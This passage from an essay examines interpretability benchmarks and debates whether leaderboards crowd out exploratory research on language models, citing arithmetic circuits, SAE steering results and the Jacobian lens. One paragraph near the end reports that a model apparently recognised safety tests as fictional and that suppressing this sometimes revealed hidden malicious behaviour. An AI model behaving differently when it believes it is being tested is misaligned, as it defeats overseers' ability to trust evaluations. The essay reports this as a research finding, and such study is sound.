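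Lindsey and colleagues give a third account, using attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a "lookup table" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and this feature leads to features for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 and "carried the 1". The MIB test is based on the hypothesis that models carry the 1 in this way, but the graph for this problem shows no sign of a carry.

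The lookup feature was also active just before the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a context nobody would have included in an addition test. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a publication year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a related finding, that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

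### How far the accounts conflict

Critics of leaderboards can count all this in their favour, since exploratory work produced three accounts that the fixed test could not have produced. But the accounts disagree with one another, and the differences between models explain only part of the disagreement:

| Work | Models | How the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| *MIB* | Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B | Digit by digit, with a carry (not confirmed) |
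| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Many neurons with simple rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1 8B | Rotation of a helix |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A rough estimate and a last-digit lookup |

GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in two rows with different explanations. Nikankin and colleagues say these models use no single coherent algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they use the clock algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes the literature as two camps, one that finds algorithms and one that finds heuristics, and tries to connect them with a layer-by-layer account of Llama-3 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models solve arithmetic digit by digit.

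Some of the conflict may be about description. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 can be described as following a simple rule or as responding to one position on the ten-step circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that ordinary decimal digits are a kind of helix, with periods of 10, 100 and so on. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found digits laid out in a circle in a late layer of a version of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow instructions, as it solved three-digit additions. That version is close to the model in which the search for a carry found nothing.

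Whether a model has a general algorithm for addition is an empirical question, because a general algorithm should also work on longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that training can improve a model's representation of digits while its accuracy still collapses on numbers with more digits than it was trained on. This counts against a general algorithm, at least in the models tested. The evidence isn't decisive, because a model could have the right procedure and fail only at representing longer numbers, and the experiment doesn't fully separate that failure from the lack of a general procedure.

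### How features can hide a shape

The conflict between lookup features and the helix may also come from the tools. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues conceded that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. They used addition as their example, because the graphs showed separate lookup features where other methods had found a helix. Each graph also covers only one prompt, while researchers tend to find structures like the helix by studying many related prompts together.

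Shattering could happen if, for example, a network places the numbers from 0 to 99 around a circle. A transcoder is trained to use few features at a time, so it may cover the circle with features that are each active along one short arc. Together they record every position accurately, but a researcher who reads them one by one sees a list of number ranges, and the list doesn't show that the ranges join up into a circle.

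In a paper first published in October 2025, a team at Anthropic showed this happening in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though for counting rather than addition. The paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), examines how Haiku predicts when to start a new line in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines are about 50 characters long and the last has reached 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46 and fits, while "aluminum" would bring it to 51 and doesn't. Haiku gets this right even though it isn't shown the text laid out on a page.

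An attribution graph gave the researchers a first outline, with features for the position in the line, the line's width and the space remaining. They then found ten features that together cover all positions from 1 to 150, with about two active at any position. When they averaged Haiku's activity at each position, the 150 points formed a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles and lies almost entirely within six dimensions. The ten features mark places along this curve, so the features and the curve describe the same object. When the researchers moved the activity to a different point on the curve, Haiku broke the line in a different place.

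The curve also made the next step easier to understand. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current position until it lines up with the curve for the line's width, which reveals when the end of the line is near. Described in terms of features, the same step becomes many separate interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They admit that the geometric description takes a lot of researchers' time and works best when people already know which quantity to look for. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) looked for a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1 8B and concluded that a helix-like structure is a reasonable target when training the model to count better.

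This makes it plausible that Haiku's lookup features for addition also lie on a helix, but a study of counting can't establish that. The study does give two examples of how a test with a fixed target can mislead. The team first tried to study line breaks without the graph, by training probes to detect quantities they thought relevant, and made little progress. They later realised they had been looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. The carry test may have failed for the same reason.

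In the second example, the test succeeded. A simple probe that assumes the count lies along a straight line predicted it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Anyone who relied on that score alone would have wrongly concluded that the count does lie along a straight line.

### Tests that leave the hypothesis open

The simplest change to MIB would be to let entrants propose their own hypotheses. The scoring method already allows this, because it compares the network's answers after a swap with what a hypothesis predicts. An entrant could, for example, propose the tens digit as the variable. But some true hypotheses are useless. If an entrant proposed that the last layer holds the answer, swapping all the activity there would always change the output as predicted, and the entry would score 100%.

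One way to deal with this is to compare descriptions of the same size. Kantamneni and Tegmark did so when they tested the helix, which describes each number with nine values. They replaced the network's activity for a number with the helix's approximation and measured how far this restored the right answer. They did the same with nine principal components and with a polynomial that also has nine terms. Higher scores are better:

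| Task | Real activity | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| *a* divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

The helix does better than both alternatives on addition and subtraction but worse than the principal components on the other two tasks, so the researchers concluded that it misses some of the structure. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, and it had no useful effect. This scored test could register a new concept because nothing in the measurement assumed a helix. Its weakness is that the people who proposed the helix also chose the alternatives, while a public leaderboard would let others enter better ones.

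*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests several rival explanations of how models decide which of two quantities is larger. It scores each explanation on how well it predicts the model's answers and, using DAS, on how well it predicts the effects of interventions. An explanation that combines several heuristics did better than the alternatives. This result only ranks it against the other explanations tested, and the paper warns that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model. The candidates also came from the structure of the task, so the test could have missed a mechanism that nobody listed.

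Another approach is to build a proposed concept into a new model and see whether it helps. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026) did this by encouraging models to arrange numbers in a chosen shape during training. The helix reached 88.2%, and a simpler arrangement with one circle for each digit reached 84.9%. Targets that recorded only how many digits a number has did not help. The similar scores for the two shapes suggest that both help by showing the model that a number such as 47 is made of 4 tens and 7 units. Anyone could propose a shape for such a test, but the test measures what is useful to a model in training, which may differ from what an existing model does.

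Contests in predicting the effects of interventions would be open to still more kinds of hypothesis, provided the organisers chose the interventions well. The swap that changed 1995 to 1998 came out as predicted, but it isn't evidence against carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one. A better test would replace the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2 while Haiku adds 36 + 59. If Haiku used those features to decide whether to carry, it should answer 83, since 1 + 2 gives a last digit of 3 and no carry. If it combines a last digit with a separate rough estimate near 92, it should answer 93. The clock account would probably also predict 93, because the larger circle would still point to 95, so this experiment could rule out carrying but probably couldn't distinguish between the other two accounts.

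Researchers can also make predictions about new inputs, which rival teams could compare even if their explanations share no internal units. Gurnee and colleagues did this on a small scale with what they call "visual illusions", sequences of characters that disrupt Haiku's tracking of its position in a line by interfering with particular attention heads. A team that believed in a different mechanism could try to predict which sequences would have this effect.

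Open-ended discovery tasks come closest to registering a new concept, because the solver has to describe something that the task doesn't name. In FIND, a benchmark that Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues released in 2023, AI agents try to describe hidden functions, and evaluators grade the descriptions. *MIB* cites it as part of an emerging line of work on automated interpretability. InterpBench, with its planted circuits, could support similar tasks. Both benchmarks have reliable answers because people built them in, but that also means every answer is a concept somebody already had. To reward a concept that nobody expected in an ordinary network, graders would have to judge the description by whether it leads to correct predictions.

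## Whether leaderboards crowd out exploratory work

A test that can't detect unexpected concepts does little harm as long as enough people look for them in other ways. Some critics fear that these people will stop, and the strong version of the objection depends on this fear.

### How displacement would happen

Suppose a university student builds a tool that reveals an unfamiliar kind of structure in one model. Reviewers ask how it scores on the standard suite, but the suite can't evaluate the tool's output, and the conference rejects the paper. After seeing this, the next student in the group works on a variant of a method that it can evaluate. Funders who can't judge the research themselves rely on the ranking, and methods near the bottom lose support, even for uses the suite didn't test.

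Each step should leave traces:

| Step | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Reviewers ask for the standard score | More papers report it, even where it fits poorly |
| Students choose scorable problems | Many small variants of accepted methods appear, and few new kinds of method |
| Funders and managers read rankings | Money and staff move soon after a ranking appears |
| Researchers drop low-scoring tools | Work on the tools' unscored uses declines too |

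The last prediction is the most useful because it distinguishes crowding out from fair correction. Researchers should use a tool less for a task it failed, but if the low score crowds out exploration, they will also give up uses that the test never covered.

Leaderboards can also only displace exploratory work if the supply of research effort is limited. The leaderboards in *MIB* are meant to give people an incentive to make progress. That incentive could draw researchers away from case studies, but it could also attract people from the rest of AI who would never have done one. In the second case, the share of exploratory papers would fall while their number stayed the same, so anyone counting papers would need to look at both the share and the number. The competition that used MIB drew only four teams, which is too few to have displaced much.

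Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks displace other work, but their examples come from other parts of AI, such as machine translation and image generation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more relevant test because they are an interpretability method. After SAEs scored badly in public evaluations, a leading laboratory gave them lower priority.

### A race that began without a leaderboard

SAE researchers were competing on a score before they had a public benchmark. Most papers compared new designs on how well they reconstruct the network's activity with few features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) warns that this habit can hide faults, such as features that are active too often to have a clear meaning. Anthropic's team had found the same fault when using its tanh penalty. Researchers can therefore focus on a convenient number even without a published ranking, because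 they need some way to show that their method is an improvement.

Karvonen and colleagues responded by measuring more things. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2 2B and Pythia-160M, and scored them on eight metrics. One metric still measures reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here *H*orig is the model's normal error in predicting the next word, *H*₀ is its error when evaluators set the activity in one layer to zero, and *H*\* is its error when they replace that activity with the SAE's approximation. If the three errors were 2, 10 and 2.4, the SAE would score (2.4 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.95.

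Other metrics test whether features match concepts. One measures feature absorption, in which a feature for words that start with S, for example, is active on 95% of them but not on the rest, because more specific features are active on those instead. Another, RAVEL, tests whether changing some features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. For spurious correlation removal (SCR), evaluators train a classifier on data in which profession and gender are correlated, switch off the features most closely tied to gender, and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the features for one profession affects only the classifier for that profession.

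The results changed which design looked best. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and specific features together, did worse than two rival designs at reconstructing activity with few features. Yet they came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual numbers of active features. Researchers competing informally on the old measures alone would have passed over this design, so in this case the suite helped it.

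Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their metrics into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. They also acknowledge that the metrics may miss what researchers learn by examining features by hand.

About a year later, David Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, found serious problems with it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored a single SAE five times with different random seeds. On one version of TPP, the SAE averaged 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before one run of each could reliably separate them. With 500 features switched off, scores on both TPP and SCR fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin concluded that nobody should use these two metrics to judge SAEs.

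TPP and SCR were two of the five metrics that had favoured Matryoshka SAEs. The other three still support the design, although Chanin did not audit the absorption metric. Choosing between similar designs is harder. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, and on several metrics each round of training produced a different winner. A team that ran the benchmark once could easily have built its next project on a chance difference.

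That would waste effort within scored research, which is a different harm from displacing exploratory research. But Chanin also calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. If a suite can gain that status in about a year, reviewers could plausibly start to expect its scores.

### A poor result for steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did more to damage the reputation of SAEs. It compared methods on two tasks: detecting whether a passage contains a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering a model to work that concept into its reply. The benchmark covers two layers in each of two models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer. Methods that need training get 144 examples per concept, half of which contain the concept.

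For steering, a language model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept (*c*), how relevant it is to the user's instruction (*r*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

A reply with ratings of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a method gets no credit for a reply that mentions the bridge in every sentence and ignores the question.

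These are the averages across the four layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of extra training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with the feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The detection score is the chance that a method rates a passage with the concept above one without it. Difference in means, which is about as simple as such a method can be, subtracts the network's average activity on examples without the concept from its average on examples with it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

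The lowest nonzero steering score is 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of the SAE-steered replies scored zero. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from labels that a language model had written for the SAE features, and they concede that shallow labels explain part of the poor result. When they used labelled examples to find a better feature for each concept (last row), detection improved greatly but steering did not. One reason for the low steering scores may therefore be that a feature that is good at recognising a concept can be poor at making the model talk about it.

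### Google DeepMind changes course

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". The team had released Gemma Scope, the collection of SAEs that AxBench tested, so it had good reason to hope for a better result.

The team had tested how well classifiers recognise harmful requests, including requests disguised by tricks absent from their training data. The researchers expected SAE features to help, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. But an ordinary linear classifier, trained directly on the network's activity, scored above 0.999 out of 1 on the new data. Classifiers that used a few SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar data but carried over to the new data less well than the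 linear classifier.

The features did help the researchers find a flaw in the data. While checking which features best separated harmful from harmless requests, they noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The researchers corrected the data, which probably helped the linear classifier too.

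A laboratory therefore moved away from a tool after poor scores, as the crowding-out argument predicts, but a ranking was not the main reason. AxBench was one of several outside results that Smith and colleagues cited, and they wrote that no single negative result would have been strong evidence. They also relied on close inspection, which had shown that many features lack a clear meaning. They expected SAEs to remain useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and advised those still working on them to spend less effort competing on reconstruction.

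Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had helped design SAEBench, objected in the comments to the choice of task. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise, so the experiment was weak evidence of how well SAEs break activity into concepts. In his view, interpretability is most valuable where nobody has data that isolates the thing of interest. For example, it may be hard to collect examples that distinguish a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's. Benchmarks with labelled examples leave out such cases by design. A member of the team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that the gap suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, but agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks.

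By the end of 2025, the team had moved further towards measurable tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how it turned from trying to understand models completely to working on objective proxy tasks, which stand in for concrete safety goals. One reason it gives is that simple steering had worked better than complex methods on a practical problem at Anthropic. The change shifted effort towards scored work, but the team chose it because it thought this would make AI safer. The turn was not universal, as OpenAI's Leo Gao defended the more ambitious goal of full understanding at about the same time.

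### What the replies changed

Within months, other researchers showed that AxBench had understated what SAEs could do. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separated features that detect something in the input from features that influence the output. One feature in Gemma is active on the word "primary". Turning it up did nothing useful at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" over and over at high strength. Turning up another feature, which promotes the word "hair", led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl with messy hair.

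To find features of the second kind, Arad and colleagues turn up each feature while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". They then check whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. Features that pass did much better on AxBench:

| Steering on Gemma-2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues ran it, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
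| SAE, only features that strongly affect the output | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Some of the gain came before filtering, so other differences in how the two teams ran the test must also have contributed. The filter appears to leave out every concept whose feature fails it, while the averages for the other methods cover all 500. The improvement is real but smaller than it looks in the table, and prompting is still far ahead.

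All three authors had worked on MIB, which had found SAE features no better than neurons at carrying a chosen concept. They then worked on improving SAEs and used another benchmark to show that they had succeeded.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. On several topics, their SAEs came close to the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA. The scores are not directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen used different and simpler concepts, which also raised the scores for prompting. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual statistical methods for choosing features still do not find the best ones for steering.

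*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) gives an example of the underlying problem. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to represent green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to features for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the code for green and inhibited that feature, the model gave the code for blue. They presented this as an informal note but also checked it with a small scored test on ten groups of similar features.

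Other results support the sceptics. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in a synthetic test. That test doesn't depend on labels or on the choice of steering strength.

Another way to defend SAEs is to accept their bad scores but argue that the scores don't matter much. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that detection and steering both start from a named concept, while SAEs are most useful for finding unknown ones. For example, an auditor might use SAEs to look for an unsuspected concept that biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher might look for one that predicts patients' health. Defenders of SAEs can make the same argument about MIB.

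DeepMind's question-mark feature is a small case of this kind, though other methods can be used for discovery too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well. It too leaves open whether SAEs are useful for other tasks.

AxBench was a useful correction, but it overstated its case. Its steering scores for SAEs were too low, which others could show because the concepts, the judge's instructions and the formula were public. It was right that prompting steers these models better than SAEs do. It did not test whether SAEs are useful for discovery, so it would have been premature to conclude that they are not, and the DeepMind team did not draw that conclusion.

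### Exploration after the verdict

Poor scores do not seem to have crowded out exploratory work with SAEs and related tools, since that work continued after March 2025. People have since made more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia using transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. Many of these were probably quick trials, but the replications and new findings that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported were more serious work. Neel Nanda and Callum McDougall, who had both signed the DeepMind announcement, co-wrote that report. A part that Nanda helped write recommends using tools such as attribution graphs to form hypotheses, and more targeted methods to test them.

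The most ambitious exploratory work since then, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026), introduced a new tool called the Jacobian lens. It lists words that a model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them. An older tool, the logit lens, converts the activity in a middle layer into words as if it came from the last layer. This produces nonsense in earlier layers because the model represents things differently there.

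The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. The researchers calculate how a small change in the activity *h* at layer ℓ and word position *t* would affect the last layer, at that position and at every later position *t′*. They then average the result over positions and a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

To read a layer, they multiply its activity by *J*, convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and look at the highest-scoring words. Averaging over many prompts removes effects that depend on one prompt. Activity that represents France, for instance, might promote "Paris" in a question about capitals and "French" in a question about languages. The average should show which words that activity tends to promote.

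When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the reply contained only the count. The lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations sometimes led to previously hidden malicious behaviour.

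Gurnee and colleagues argue that these representations work somewhat like a global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes information available to many processes in the brain at once. When they suppressed the representations, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. They also acknowledge that the lens in its basic form finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and that its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

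A leaderboard for circuits has no obvious place for a claim like this, but other people could still check it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe several rounds of questions to the team before publication. The report changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

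This shows that exploration survived at Anthropic, probably the last place where it would disappear. The company publishes on its own website, so no conference reviewer can demand a score, and its researchers have salaries and access to Claude's internals. Doctoral students, by contrast, need accepted papers to get jobs. A better test for crowding out would therefore compare what students in university groups started work on before and after the suites appeared.

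Potts, who helped build the AxBench benchmark, would be unhappy to see students give up exploratory work. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, written seven months after AxBench, Potts (2025) wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way", with wild exploratory experiments alongside careful theory. But Potts also wants more cases in which interpretability improves a model. Potts's support for exploration is weak evidence about what students will do, because people can sincerely value exploration and still create incentives against it.

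### Narrowing in the rest of machine learning

Machine learning has had benchmarks for much longer than interpretability, so any harm should be easier to see there. Koch and Peterson credit benchmarks with organising AI research, but also argue that benchmarks led to a monoculture in which researchers had little reason to explore beyond larger and larger neural networks. Lotfi and colleagues cite a study by Klinger and colleagues, which found that the range of topics in AI research had narrowed and that work involving companies tended to be less diverse than academic work.

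It is hard to say how much of this is due to benchmarks. Neural networks began to work very well over the same period, which could have narrowed the field by itself. Lotfi and colleagues concede that funding and computing costs also play a part. They cite an analysis of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI tools produced more but collectively covered fewer topics. That analysis is about the effects of AI tools on science, so it doesn't show that benchmarks narrow research.

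Individual cases show the mechanism more clearly. Researchers had tried neural networks for machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems, backed by years of tuning and software, dominated until about 2014. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the new approach had to wait until it could immediately compete with a mature one. They do not claim that benchmarks prevented neural translation, since benchmarks eventually confirmed its success. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to detect fakes, gained acceptance more easily. Their inventors did not claim in 2014 to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that their paper was strong enough, but the conference accepted it and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

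Hardt accepts the main criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research, and asks why they drove progress anyway. He answers that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though scores do not. Models that did better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, also tended to do better on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet models on ImageNot from scratch, the models ranked in the same order.

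Crowding out does less harm when the winner on one dataset is also better elsewhere, because most of the effort is then useful even if thousands of people compete on that dataset. Interpretability rankings don't yet carry over this reliably. Chanin checked whether SAEBench's metrics ranked SAEs in the same order, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.44 for very different SAEs and 0.08 for similar ones. Methods for finding circuits also rank differently on planted and ordinary circuits. If interpretability researchers followed rankings as eagerly as image researchers did, they would have much less reason to expect the winners to be better in general.

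Hardt adds that even in machine learning, rankings have become less stable. Many language model benchmarks now combine multiple tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones.

### Who gets credit without a shared test

Without shared tests, researchers still have to decide whose work deserves attention, and they may favour whoever has the most impressive model and tools. The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku needed access to a private model and a transcoder with 30 million features. A student could not have produced them or repeated them on the same model, however good their ideas. MIB, in contrast, uses models that anyone can download and scores unknown and famous entrants by the same rules.

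AxBench supports this argument. Each training example cost less than $0.00006 to generate, so the 144 examples for a concept cost under one cent. Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, could challenge a result from Stanford with a single data-centre processor and run some of the experiments on a gaming graphics card. They didn't need Stanford's permission or a reputation of their own, because they could report scores on a scale that readers already knew.

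But benchmarks can also favour well-funded laboratories. Lotfi and colleagues argue that extra computing power and engineers give a very direct advantage when researchers compete for small gains on shared tasks. They also cite evidence that a few companies gained an edge on AI leaderboards by testing models privately without disclosing it. MIB hides its final test data, but a large laboratory can still try many more versions of a method on the public data before submitting.

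Exploratory work can also take little compute. The Jacobian lens needs a thousand prompts and no separately trained replacement model, which helps explain how outsiders could try it on open models so soon. Access was a bigger obstacle for them than compute, because they could not check the findings about Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the model itself.
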